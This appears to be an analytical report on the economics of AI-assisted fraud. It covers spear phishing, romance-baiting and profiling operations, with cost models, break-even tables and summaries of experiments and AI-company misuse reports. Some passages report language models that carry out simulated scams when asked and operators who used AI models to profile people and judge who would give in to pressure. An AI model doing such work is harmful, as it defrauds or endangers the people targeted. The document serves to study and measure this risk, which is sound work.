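The choice of cover story had a larger effect than the amount of information. Each attacker had to use three cover stories, and the emails for one of them, mostly fake job applications, had about eight times the odds of success of emails about a bank account problem. Emails that impersonated a friend or co-worker also did much better than those that impersonated a company, though the attackers chose whom to impersonate, so other features of those emails may explain part of the difference. A good profile might therefore help mainly by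 showing the attacker which cover story to use.

SpearSim differs considerably from real fraud. The recipients were protecting a fictional person's accounts, and the experiment counted an attack as successful if they said they would reply or flag the email for later. They knew their character only from a short description, so an attacker who mentioned a co-worker could not exploit a real relationship.

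The survey by Francia and colleagues, in which participants said they would click most often on the most detailed emails, used real workplaces and co-workers. The software let the model choose the sender, and that choice seems to have mattered a lot. Participants said they would click on 47% of the emails in which a named person mentioned the recipient's co-worker, all of which were among the 358 most detailed emails. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58 emails in that group, lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace.

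The model had the same kinds of information in both cases, so the difference must come from how it used that information or from which participants received which emails. Francia and colleagues did not assign the sender at random, and 58 emails is a small sample. Still, the result is consistent with SpearSim's finding that a few facts in a believable story are more useful than a long list of facts.

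Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who said they would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, an organisation would get less warning of a tailored attack even when it fails, and the attacker would have more time to reach other employees.

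### A week of conversation

In a longer fraud, an attacker can learn about the victim by talking to them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could build trust this way. The paper studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

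The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and told them they would chat with two people over seven days for a study of online relationships. One was actually an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. Participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human (P = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust. They sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said talking to it was "almost addictive".

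The percentages mean that 10 people complied with the AI and 4 with the human. Every participant had both partners, so the statistical significance of this difference depends on how many people agreed to only one of the two requests. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact test gives P = 0.03. If one of them refused the AI, P rises to 0.07. The evidence that the AI gained more trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got more compliance.

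The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were recruited from the university, given six hours of training, and much less experienced than professional scammers. Experts might have done better, although *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now beat expert humans at persuasion in text conversations. Persuading someone is a different task from befriending them, but the result makes it less likely that inexperience explains the whole gap.

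Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money, and trust does not always lead to payment. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy in conversations about charitable giving, but did not consistently affect donations. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people a romance scam would defraud. It does show that an AI agent can sustain a false friendship for a week with people who believe it is human.

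The only tailoring Gressel and colleagues report before the first message was choosing a partner of the opposite gender. They do not describe giving either partner a researched profile of the participant. Once the conversation began, the agent learned from what participants wrote and kept summaries of earlier days. It sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting someone's name or introducing itself again, but participants readily accepted the excuse that it was forgetful.

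Someone who sends a single email with the wrong name seldom gets a chance to fix the mistake. A profile's accuracy may therefore matter less once the target has started to reply, because the sender then has more chances to recover from errors.

### Research before contact or learning during it

This evidence may mean that profiles give attackers a real but modest advantage, in which case cheap research will increase the number of tailored attacks. Another reading is that cheap, fluent conversation is the larger change, because an agent can start without knowing anything about a person and learn what it needs during the conversation.

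The size of the advantage determines how many people are worth profiling. Suppose that a generic attack succeeds 1% of the time and a profile costs five cents. If the profile makes success 1.05 times as likely, as personal information did for political persuasion, it pays only for people who would lose more than $100. If it makes success 1.8 times as likely, as tailoring did for clicks in Braunschweig, it pays for anyone who would lose more than about $6. In the invented population used earlier, about 6% of people are above the first threshold and everyone is above the second. Neither multiplier comes from actual losses, but the comparison shows that the number of people worth profiling depends heavily on whether personal information helps fraud about as much as it helped political persuasion or as much as it helped phishing.

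The political experiments give some support to the second reading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that holding a conversation added about seven or eight times as many points as supplying personal information. They tested personal information within conversations, where any model could learn a participant's views from the replies, so the 0.43 points measure what the information added to whatever the model could learn anyway. A profile could help more in a single email, where the attacker can't learn from replies before making the request.

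However, Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation, although their experiments should have detected one as large as Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The results may differ because of the models or how they argued. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and a longer exchange leaves room for more of them. A scammer who wants affection or obedience does not get it by listing facts, so the advantage of conversation in politics is only indirect evidence about fraud.

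Accounts from inside scam operations fit the second reading better. A trafficking victim who had worked in a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that new recruits had to get "key information" from each person by asking for it during the first few conversations. It included the person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team used it to decide whether to continue. Scammers also looked for loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism.

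Such conversations can reveal how much money someone has and whether they are likely to hand it over, both of which public profiles show poorly. Someone who describes their savings and replies warmly every evening gives the scammer better evidence than an agent could get from a job title. If a chatbot can hold these conversations cheaply, an attacker may have little reason to research people before contacting them.

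A profile could be most useful to an attacker for getting the first reply. Gressel and colleagues told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so their experiment could not show how many people would have ignored a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and acknowledge that people may not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study. A message about someone's work or hobby might start conversations that a generic greeting would not. The replies to personalized emails in the Milan trial suggest this, but there were far too few to settle the question.

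Whether personal information helps probably depends on the kind of fraud. Facts collected beforehand are likely to help when one message has to make a false identity believable, as with a fake invoice or a request from a supposed colleague, if the facts are correct and fit the story. In romance and investment scams, the ability to hold thousands of patient conversations is probably a larger change than the ability to collect facts. The evidence for the claim about romance and investment scams is weaker, because the only direct test of trust had 22 participants and did not vary what the agent knew at the start.

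Separating the effect of personal information from the effect of conversation would take an experiment with four groups. Some participants would receive a single message and others would have a conversation, and the agent would have a researched profile for half of each set. If the profile raised the number of first replies but made no difference after a week of talking, attackers would have reason to spend only a few cents on an opening line and learn the rest from the victim during the conversation.

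## What an automated attack costs and when it pays

Researching a person and writing them an email now costs a few cents. Several teams have measured this, and their figures agree fairly well. The attacker's revenue per email is much less certain, because it depends on how many people click, how many of those lose money, and how much they lose, and the field trials measured only clicks.

### What the cost figures include

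Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing their agent's work by hand. They took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds to collect about as much information on a person as the agent usually found, and another 10 minutes and 10 seconds to write the email, or about 34 minutes in all. The agent did the same work for about four cents in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the researchers timed themselves on only four targets.

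The 92% cost reduction in the paper's conclusion is actually the time saved when a person still checks the agent's work, which took 2 minutes and 41 seconds per message.

Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or just under three cents each. About $20 went on search fees, and the other $100 is what renting their graphics processor for 50.5 hours would have cost at $2 an hour. Each email took about 45 seconds. Reading web pages and writing profiles used 59% of the computing time, and writing the emails used 22%, so most of the cost was for research. The human in that trial took seven minutes per person only because the researchers had set that limit.

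| Study | Automated cost per email | What the cost covers | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | About 4 cents | Web research and writing, using commercial models | 34 minutes |
| Czybik and colleagues | Under 3 cents | Search fees, and rented computing for research and writing | 7 minutes |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.4 cents | Writing only | – |

None of these figures includes building the software, obtaining a list of targets or dealing with people who respond. They also apply only when the target is easy to identify. Profiling a heavy Twitter user cost Du and colleagues 59 cents, and each attempt to unmask an anonymous account cost Lermen and colleagues $1 to $4. At $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average wage, 59 cents would pay for about 16 minutes of human work and $4 for nearly two hours.

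### A model of the attacker's profit

Heiding and colleagues combined their costs and click rates in a simple model, in which the expected profit from one target is

mpq − wt − C

Here m is the money a successful attack brings in, p is the chance that the target clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to money. The attacker spends t hours on each target, valued at a wage of w, and pays C for computing and delivery. (The paper prints the cost as wt − C, but its results come from adding the two.)

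They set m at $136, based on industry estimates, and q at 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%, which are conversion rates from legitimate marketing. For their fully automated emails, p was 53.8% and t was one minute. C was five cents, with four cents for the language models and one for web domains, since spam filters tend to block a domain after about 100 emails and a new one costs about $1.

The wage was either $34.55 an hour, the American average, or $2.25, the global average. The calculation for the middle conversion rate and the lower wage is:

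- Revenue per target: $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.7194
- Cost per target: $2.25 ÷ 60 + $0.05 = $0.0875
- Profit per target: $1.7194 − $0.0875 = $1.6319

The attacker must also recover the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. Each email earns $1.6319 before this cost, so the attacker breaks even at 9,878 targets. The break-even point is 2,832 targets at the high conversion rate and 45,860 at the low one, which is still small for a phishing campaign.

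The model also compares automated emails with human ones, but it overstates the labour that the human ones require. It counts 15 minutes for every generic email and 30 minutes for every expert one, even though everyone in the trial's control group received the same email, as did everyone in the expert group.

An attacker who spread the time spent writing the expert email over thousands of recipients would pay little more than the one-cent delivery cost for each. At the trial's click rates and the middle conversion rate, the email would earn $1.72 per target, slightly more than the automated emails earned, and the attacker would have no software to build.

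A single email would probably be less effective with a more varied audience, but writing a new version for another occupation takes half an hour, which costs only $1.13 at the lower wage. The paper's main claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, depends on counting that half hour again for every recipient.

### The effect of a lower click rate

The 53.8% click rate came from volunteers who had agreed to receive targeted emails. In Braunschweig, where staff had been warned, people clicked on 10.0% of the automated emails sent. This rate includes emails that bounced, because the attacker pays for those too. If the model uses 10% instead and nothing else changes, the break-even points are much higher.

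| Conversion rate (q) | Break-even at 53.8% clicks | Break-even at 10% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 targets | Never |
| 2.35% | 9,878 targets | About 69,000 targets |
| 7.9% | 2,832 targets | About 16,000 targets |

At the low conversion rate, the attacker loses about half a cent on every email, so sending more increases the loss. Revenue scales linearly with the conversion rate, but costs stay the same, so a low enough rate turns the profit into a loss. Heiding and colleagues write that profit estimates "scale linearly with the conversion rate", but this is true only of revenue.

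That loss depends on the minute a person spends checking each email, which accounts for 3.75 of the 8.75 cents. Without that check, each email brings in about three cents more than it costs, and the attacker breaks even after roughly 510,000 targets.

A criminal in late 2026 would probably pay less than this development cost, because they could get a coding agent to do much of the programming or buy a finished tool. If the software cost $1,000, the middle break-even point at a 10% click rate would fall from about 69,000 targets to 4,300. The software's price affects whether a criminal starts, but not which people are worth attacking once they have it.

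Better filters would reduce clicks further, but they cost money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a leading language model cost between $3.36 and $8.94 at 2025 prices. If 1 email in 100 is phishing, roughly the share they cite, the defender pays 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email screened, about four to ten times what the attacker spent on it. At 10% clicks and the middle conversion rate, that email would have earned the attacker 32 cents on average, so screening every message this way would cost more than it saved. Using a cheaper filter first and sending only doubtful messages to the language model would be more cost-effective.

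### The conversion rate and the payoff

The least certain number in the model is q. The three borrowed rates are the lowest (real estate), median and highest (food and drink) among marketing industries. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that phishing may convert better or worse than marketing.

The figures for phishing could well be higher or lower than those for marketing. A shopper who follows an advertisement must decide to spend money, while a phishing victim may only have to type a password, which seems to cost nothing. But the shopper's payment is revenue as soon as it arrives, whereas a stolen password is worth something only if it works, the account contains something of value, and the criminal can extract it. The marketing figures are best treated as three test values for the model, and there is no reason to think the middle one is the most likely.

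The single payoff of $136 causes a different problem, because an average can't be used to identify which people are worth attacking. Heiding and colleagues note that individual attacks may bring in anything from almost nothing to millions of dollars, and they assume that the chance of success is unrelated to the amount. The average may still be adequate for estimating the profit of a whole campaign.

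Suppose 1 success in 100 brings in $10,000 and the other 99 bring in $36 each. The average is still about $136. With a 10% click rate and the middle conversion rate, emailing one of the $36 people brings in 8.5 cents on average and costs 8.75 cents. The campaign as a whole is profitable, but it loses a little money on 99% of the people it targets. If the attacker could recognise the valuable 1%, it would be most profitable to email only them.

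### Whether tailoring earns back its cost

A criminal who already sends generic phishing has to compare the extra cost of tailoring with the value of the extra clicks.

The published click rates in Braunschweig were 10.0% for automated spear phishing and 3.9% for generic phishing, a gain of 6.1 clicks per 100 emails. At $136 per success and the middle conversion rate, those clicks are worth

$136 × 0.061 × 0.0235 ≈ $0.20 per recipient

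Czybik and colleagues spent three cents on each email, so tailoring brings in more than six times its cost. The fairer comparison, which uses only employees with public information, gives a smaller gain. Recipients clicked on 330 of 3,310 tailored emails and 32 of 600 generic ones, a difference of 4.6 clicks per 100 emails.

The table gives the value of the extra clicks in cents per recipient, for comparison with the three-cent cost.

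| Comparison | Extra clicks per 100 | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 6.1 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 65.5 |
| Only people with public information | 4.6 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 49.8 |
| The same people, against the survey invitation alone | 4.0 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 42.6 |
| People with short profiles | 7.2 | 5.9 | 23.1 | 77.7 |
| People with long profiles | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 11.0 |

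At the middle conversion rate, tailoring earns the attacker much more than it costs for most targets, but only slightly more for those with long profiles. At the low rate, it is unclear whether tailoring pays. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4.6 clicks runs from about 2.6 to 6.7, so the extra clicks are worth between 2.1 and 5.5 cents.

The smaller gain also means the software takes longer to pay for itself. A criminal earns about 12 cents more per recipient from tailored emails than from generic ones. Recovering the $16,120 cost at that rate takes about 136,000 recipients, nearly 14 times the 9,878 in the original model. With a $1,000 tool, it would take about 8,500.

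These calculations assume that people who click on a tailored email are as likely to lose money as those who click on a generic one. If 2.35% of clicks on generic emails end with the victim losing money, tailored emails no longer have an advantage once their rate falls below about 1.5%. A trial that measured what people did after clicking would be more useful than another measurement of click rates.

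### Cheap labour and cheap software

Replacing 34 minutes of skilled work with a few cents of automation saves much more where wages are high. At the American wage, 34 minutes costs about $19. At the global average wage it costs $1.26, and the seven minutes allowed in Braunschweig cost only 26 cents.

The table gives the value threshold (the per-target cost divided by pq) for each method. It uses the Braunschweig click rates and the middle conversion rate, and adds one cent per email for web domains. The last column gives the share of people above the threshold in the invented population used earlier.

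| Method | Cost per target | Click rate | Value threshold | Share worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, American wage | $4.04 | 24% | $716 | 0.6% |
| By hand, global average wage | $0.27 | 24% | $48 | 15% |
| Automated, with a minute of low-wage checking | $0.09 | 10% | $37 | 21% |
| Automated, without checking | $0.04 | 10% | $17 | 53% |

In this example, moving the work from an American to someone earning the global average wage makes about 25 times as many people worth attacking. Replacing that worker with software multiplies the number again by only 1.4 to 3.5, because the human's higher click rate makes up for much of the extra cost. Many people worth less than $100 to a criminal were therefore potentially profitable targets before language models existed.

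The comparison overstates how well a low-paid worker would do, because a senior security researcher achieved the 24% click rate. Few people with that skill and fluency in the victim's language would work for $2.25 an hour. At the middle conversion rate, handwritten emails earn more per target than automated ones with a minute of checking only if the writer costs less than about $4.50 an hour.

Software's advantage is larger when the comparison is with the 34-minute method. If manual research achieved the same 53.8% click rate as the agent, the threshold would be about $1,530 at the American wage, $100 at the global average wage and $7 with automation. For most criminals, the advantage probably falls between those in the two comparisons. In both, low wages account for a large part of the fall in the threshold.

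Software has a clearer advantage in volume. Someone who spends seven minutes on each target can write to about 17,000 people in a working year. One graphics processor, running nonstop at 45 seconds per email, could generate about 700,000 in a year, and a criminal can rent more processors without hiring or supervising anyone. Many people who were already profitable to target with low-wage labour may have escaped attack because there were too few workers to reach them.

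### The cost of conversation

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into revenue, which probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. This work may be small for a fake login page, but it is most of the job in a romance or investment scam. Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the labour in romance-baiting operations is systematised conversation that software could take over. Much of this labour is forced, so a market wage is a poor measure of what it costs the operators.

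Two experiments from late 2026 measured the cost of automated conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace scam in which the seller asks for an advance fee of $35 or $70. Language models played both seller and buyer in 1,200 conversations, which cost $18.12 in total, or 1.5 cents per conversation and about 2.5 cents for each one in which the buyer paid. Eight of the ten models tested would carry out the scam when asked.

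The two figures imply that about 60% of the simulated buyers paid, which is surely far too high for real people. But even if only 1 real buyer in 1,000 paid, the conversations would cost about $15 per payment, still less than half the smaller fee.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) studied a longer fraud in *Cheap Date?*, a preprint published in December, by having AI agents attempt romance scams in a synthetic online environment. They found that mid-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Safeguards stopped the leading commercial models from carrying out the scam, and very small models could not complete it by themselves.

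EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), a news report on the preprint, describes ten runs of each of 19 models in an environment that linked dating, social networking and email services. In 21 runs, the agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Successful runs with open models cost an average of about 20 cents, while the average for all runs was about 30 cents. Dividing the total cost of all 190 runs by the 21 successes gives about $2.70 per success, but a real scammer would pay less by dropping the models that failed.

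The simulated victims were told to comply, so the experiment shows what it costs to complete the steps of the scam with someone who never resists. According to EconoTimes, the researchers say that longer conversations, less compliant targets and account bans should be tested next. All three would raise the cost of a real scam. The 20 cents also covers only the language model. At the global average wage, it would pay for about five minutes of human work, far less than a scam lasting weeks requires. An agent would also cost more than 20 cents over those weeks, and the saving of more than 90% has not been tested over that long a period.

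A rough calculation shows why conversation may matter more than research. Suppose that a reply costs the attacker k to handle, and treat the click rate p as the reply rate. The value threshold becomes

V* = (c/p + k)/q

where c is the cost of the first message, including research. As an invented example, suppose that a low-paid worker spends an hour on each person who replies, at $2.25, while an agent does the same for 20 cents. The first message costs 27 cents and gets a 24% response by hand, or costs four cents and gets 10% with software. In both cases, 2.35% of those who reply eventually pay.

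| Research and first message | Conversation | Value threshold | Share worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | $144 | 4% |
| Automated | By hand | $113 | 5% |
| By hand | Automated | $57 | 12% |
| Automated | Automated | $26 | 32% |

Automating only the research hardly changes who is worth attacking, because the attacker still has to spend an hour with each person who replies. Automating only the conversation changes it much more, and automating both changes it most. In a fraud where research takes half an hour and replies take seconds to handle, automating only the research would have a larger effect than automating only the conversation. Cheap reconnaissance should therefore widen the choice of victims most in frauds that need only one message.

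### Paying to move the money

The profit model also assumes that the attacker keeps all $136 and loses nothing to money mules or reversed transfers. If the attacker kept half, the break-even point at a 10% click rate and the middle conversion rate would rise from about 69,000 targets to 223,000. If the attacker kept less than 27%, every email would lose money. Sending the emails unchecked, at four cents each, would lower that threshold to about 13%.

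At these prices, further savings on research add little to the profit from a typical victim. Cutting the cost of an email from four cents to one would save the attacker three cents per target, or about $13 per successful theft, since only 1 target in 425 pays. The attacker would gain slightly more by keeping another tenth of the $136.

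## What real scam operations and victim figures show

Leaked files from scam compounds, AI companies' reports on banned accounts, and official loss figures give some evidence of how criminals use cheap AI. Fraudsters clearly use it to reach people of modest means in many countries, but they seem to use it mostly to talk to those people and much less to research them beforehand. Most documented uses of AI to profile individuals are by governments and political groups.

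### One worker's 50,000 targets

Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an investigation with the American documentary series FRONTLINE, draws on records that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil smuggled out of a scam centre in Myanmar. Koorimannil, a trafficking victim from southern India, had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and make each target fall in love within four days. In one month he targeted about 50,000 people from at least 17 countries. His targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a building painter in Germany, a security guard in Poland and a student in Indonesia.

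Herley's targeted attacker would have ignored nearly all of these people, but Koorimannil can't have researched many of them either. Fifty thousand people a month is about 1,700 a day. Workers in such compounds usually work 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025), which would leave about half a minute per person. Koorimannil said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even if he chatted with 100 new people every day, he would reach only 3,000 in a month, or 6% of the total. Most of the others probably got an opening message and never answered.

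The investigation describes no software that did Koorimannil's research for him, though software could have done it. According to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026), the scammers' software helped them work in dozens of languages, generate replies, develop credible characters and track employees' performance. Koorimannil may have learned people's occupations by chatting with them, since the former scam worker who spoke to Gressel and colleagues said that recruits had to ask each person about their job. The records fit an operation that contacts almost anyone and then finds out about the people who reply.

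The records cover only one worker and one month. Without similar records from before language models, they can't show whether the range of targets has widened. The Associated Press calls all 50,000 people victims but does not report how many lost money.

### What the scammers' software does

The investigation relied partly on C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats. Its analyst Michael Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, examined two sets of commercial software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. AI models did four jobs in them:

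- They translated messages. One product covered more than 100 languages and let a worker talk to several people in different languages at once.
- They helped workers play a role. A worker could give a chatbot information about a profession and then get suggestions for answering as a member of it.
- They wrote automatic replies and suggested follow-up messages.
- They monitored the workers, many of whom were trafficking victims, and produced reports on their performance.

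The software could also record which targets a colleague had already spoken to, transfer targets between workers, and track emotional changes in a target's replies. These features help scammers manage people after making contact. The nearest thing to reconnaissance was a tool that generated random phone numbers and screened them on messaging services. A random number reveals little about its owner beyond the country.

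Translation could explain much of the reach in Koorimannil's records. A worker who speaks no Polish has almost no chance of defrauding a security guard who speaks only Polish, whatever the worker knows about him. Translation lets the worker communicate with any Polish speaker, without any research on individuals. Di Girolamo points out that it also lets the compounds recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak.

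Di Girolamo's evidence is better on what the software could do than on how scammers used it. Some of the code was encrypted, and part of the description comes from a 2024 advertisement seeking an engineer to build one of the products. The Associated Press reports that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to TRM Labs' analysis of cryptocurrency payments. This shows that successful criminals thought the software was worth buying, but not how much of the money they made because of it.

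AI companies' records of misuse show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scammers the company had banned were fitting AI into their existing methods, and that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a Cambodian network used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling scams. Its workers researched material for dating profiles, but the aim was to make their own false identities convincing. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan man held in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, says that many of the forced labourers there used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages to Americans.

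An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, so it would miss a criminal who profiled victims with a downloaded one. But these reports favour striking cases, and Anthropic, for example, says it publishes the most notable and novel activity it finds rather than typical misuse. If it had caught fraudsters profiling thousands of ordinary people, it would have had good reason to include the case.

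### How fraudsters find people to defraud

Many fraudsters choose their targets, and they can use targeted advertising to do it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation in which scammers, very probably in Cambodia, bought social media ads for an expensive dating and escort service. They aimed the ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to the men who followed the link. Human workers using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks".

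The scammers didn't need to research any of these men. The advertising platform already had information about its users' interests, and a man who clicked showed that the offer appealed to him. The ads were a cheap way to sort likely victims from everyone else, as Herley thought the absurd Nigerian email did, and they also screened for expensive tastes.

The scammers estimated what each man was worth only after they had begun talking to him. They calculated how much they might get in a final payment, which they called the "kill", and had ChatGPT list the amounts in daily reports. By then they knew what each man had already paid and how he responded to pressure.

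Another group in the same OpenAI report advertised fake law firms that promised to recover money lost to scams. Anyone who answered had probably been defrauded before and was eager to get the money back, which made them a very attractive target. Again, the scammers didn't have to look anyone up. The FBI warned that this scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

OpenAI also describes a network that looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to social media posts about golf. This is narrower than a mass mailing but still targets a type of person. OpenAI's investigators think the way a scam reaches people contributes significantly to its success, regardless of how much AI it uses, but they acknowledge that their evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons.

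Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest automated operation of this kind. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas, although it advertised the service as entirely human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user. Users paid for more messages once they used up their quota. The studio hired real people for live video calls and other tasks the AI could not do.

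These users had come to the apps themselves, so the studio had no need to profile them. It saved money by automating the conversation instead.

### Where AI has profiled people

Financial criminals have used AI for profiling in at least one documented case. Anthropic (2025) reports that an operator used its model Claude to analyse "stealer logs", which contain data taken from infected computers, and to profile the victims. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the operator was on a Russian-speaking forum. The profiling relied on private data, as did Carlini and colleagues' experiment with the Enron emails, and in this case the data had already been stolen. The case is evidence that criminals find profiles useful, but not that they can build them cheaply from public sources.

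Attackers also use AI to research companies. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that some attackers had models map the hierarchies of large firms, especially their finance, internal security and human resources departments. They could then write to employees who had special computer privileges or access to sensitive data. This is the most direct evidence that automated research can expose people who are neither rich nor well known, though attackers target them for what their employer has.

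Many other cases suggest more intensive attacks on people who were already valuable targets. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes government-backed groups that used Google's Gemini to profile high-value targets. In one of Google's cases from May, an attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Automated research makes it easier to investigate one person in this much detail or more.

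The table lists cases in which AI helped to profile people for espionage, political influence or repression.

| Reported by | Operator, as the company assessed it | People profiled | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | North Korean government group | Staff of defence and security companies | Gathered job roles and salaries for use by fake recruiters |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Iranian government group | Individuals already chosen as targets | Devised a persona to suit the target's biography |
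| OpenAI | Users probably in China | US state officials and policy analysts | Wrote flattering invitations to paid consulting work |
| Anthropic | Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts | Compiled personal files |
| Anthropic | Iran-linked group | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Added public information to an existing list |
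| Anthropic | Group aligned with the Chinese government | Religious leaders, Falun Gong members and some private citizens | Wrote dossiers that included scandals and other leverage |
| Anthropic | Group aligned with the Chinese government | People in Syria who might have access to Uyghur soldiers | Looked for money troubles, separated families and disillusionment |
| Anthropic | Group linked to the Iranian opposition movement MEK | People inside Iran | Helped sort people by age, occupation, politics and arrest history |

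Officials, journalists and other prominent people dominate the first half of the table, but private citizens appear in the second. The Chinese religious-affairs operation once employed many teams of analysts. Anthropic says a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. This fits the economic argument that cheaper research makes more people worth targeting, except that the operator wants political control rather than money. A government may find it worthwhile to investigate an ordinary churchgoer who has too little money to interest a fraudster, if doing so costs only a few cents.

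The operation in Syria is unusual because Claude looked for signs that a person might give in to pressure. It processed conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and the operator focused particularly on people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in the local dialect, some of which offered payment for information. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted. The case shows that an operator was willing to rely on AI to judge susceptibility, but it doesn't show whether those judgments were accurate.

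The MEK-linked group impersonated a real activist on Telegram and talked to his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. It then analysed about 52,000 messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. The conversations also served as research, since each exchange gave the group more material for the next.

These operations also show how automated analysis can narrow a search. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Anthropic does not say how many people wrote the tweets, so the share of them that the unit selected is unknown. But if fraudsters used agents in the same way, they would examine many people and contact very few.

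### What the loss figures can show

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026). That was 25% more than in 2024, but losses were growing at least as fast before. Di Girolamo gives the FTC's totals as $5.9 billion for 2021 and $12.5 billion for 2024, an average increase of about 28% a year. The totals therefore show no jump when AI agents became able to do research, although a trend this steep could easily hide a small effect.

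These statistics miss most fraud. The FTC estimates that Americans lost close to $200 billion in 2024, so reported losses were about 6% of the total. If the share of losses that victims reported had risen from 6.3% to 7.8%, the official figure would have risen by a quarter without any increase in fraud.

The rise also doesn't show who lost the money. The additional $3.2 billion could have come from 3.2 million people who lost $1,000 each or from 32,000 who lost $100,000 each. Only the first would suggest that fraud was spreading through the long tail, while the second would be consistent with scammers researching wealthy victims more effectively. Distinguishing between these cases requires the number of victims and the distribution of their losses, preferably by income and by how the scammer made contact.

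The FBI counted about $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025. That figure is too low as an estimate of all fraud involving AI, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. They may suspect that a voice or video was fake, but they can't see a profile compiled before the first message. The FBI's category can also include frauds in which AI was not used for research, so the figure doesn't estimate losses from fraud that involved AI reconnaissance.

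The Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 scam victims aged 32 to 90, who ranged from academics and IT professionals to people struggling to make ends meet. Each had lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million, and only one had got any money back. The journalists did not choose these people to represent all victims, and those with large losses may be more likely to come forward. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had sent them messages, and three in ten said they had lost money or personal information. Since nearly everyone already gets scam messages, the number of people contacted can hardly rise. The number of messages that use research about the recipient could still change, but the poll did not measure it.

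Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing and says that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. These widely quoted figures come from Heiding and colleagues' volunteer trial and profit model, not from Microsoft's observations of real attacks, so they add no independent evidence.

### Other reasons for the growth in fraud

Even complete figures would reflect several changes at once, and cheap labour is probably one of the most important. Fortune reports that hundreds of thousands of people work in scam operations under duress. Myanmar Witness (2026), a project that documents abuses in Myanmar, identified more than 137 suspected compounds in Southeast Asia and found signs of forced labour or other abuse at about half of them. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing can afford to target people of modest means even without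 AI.

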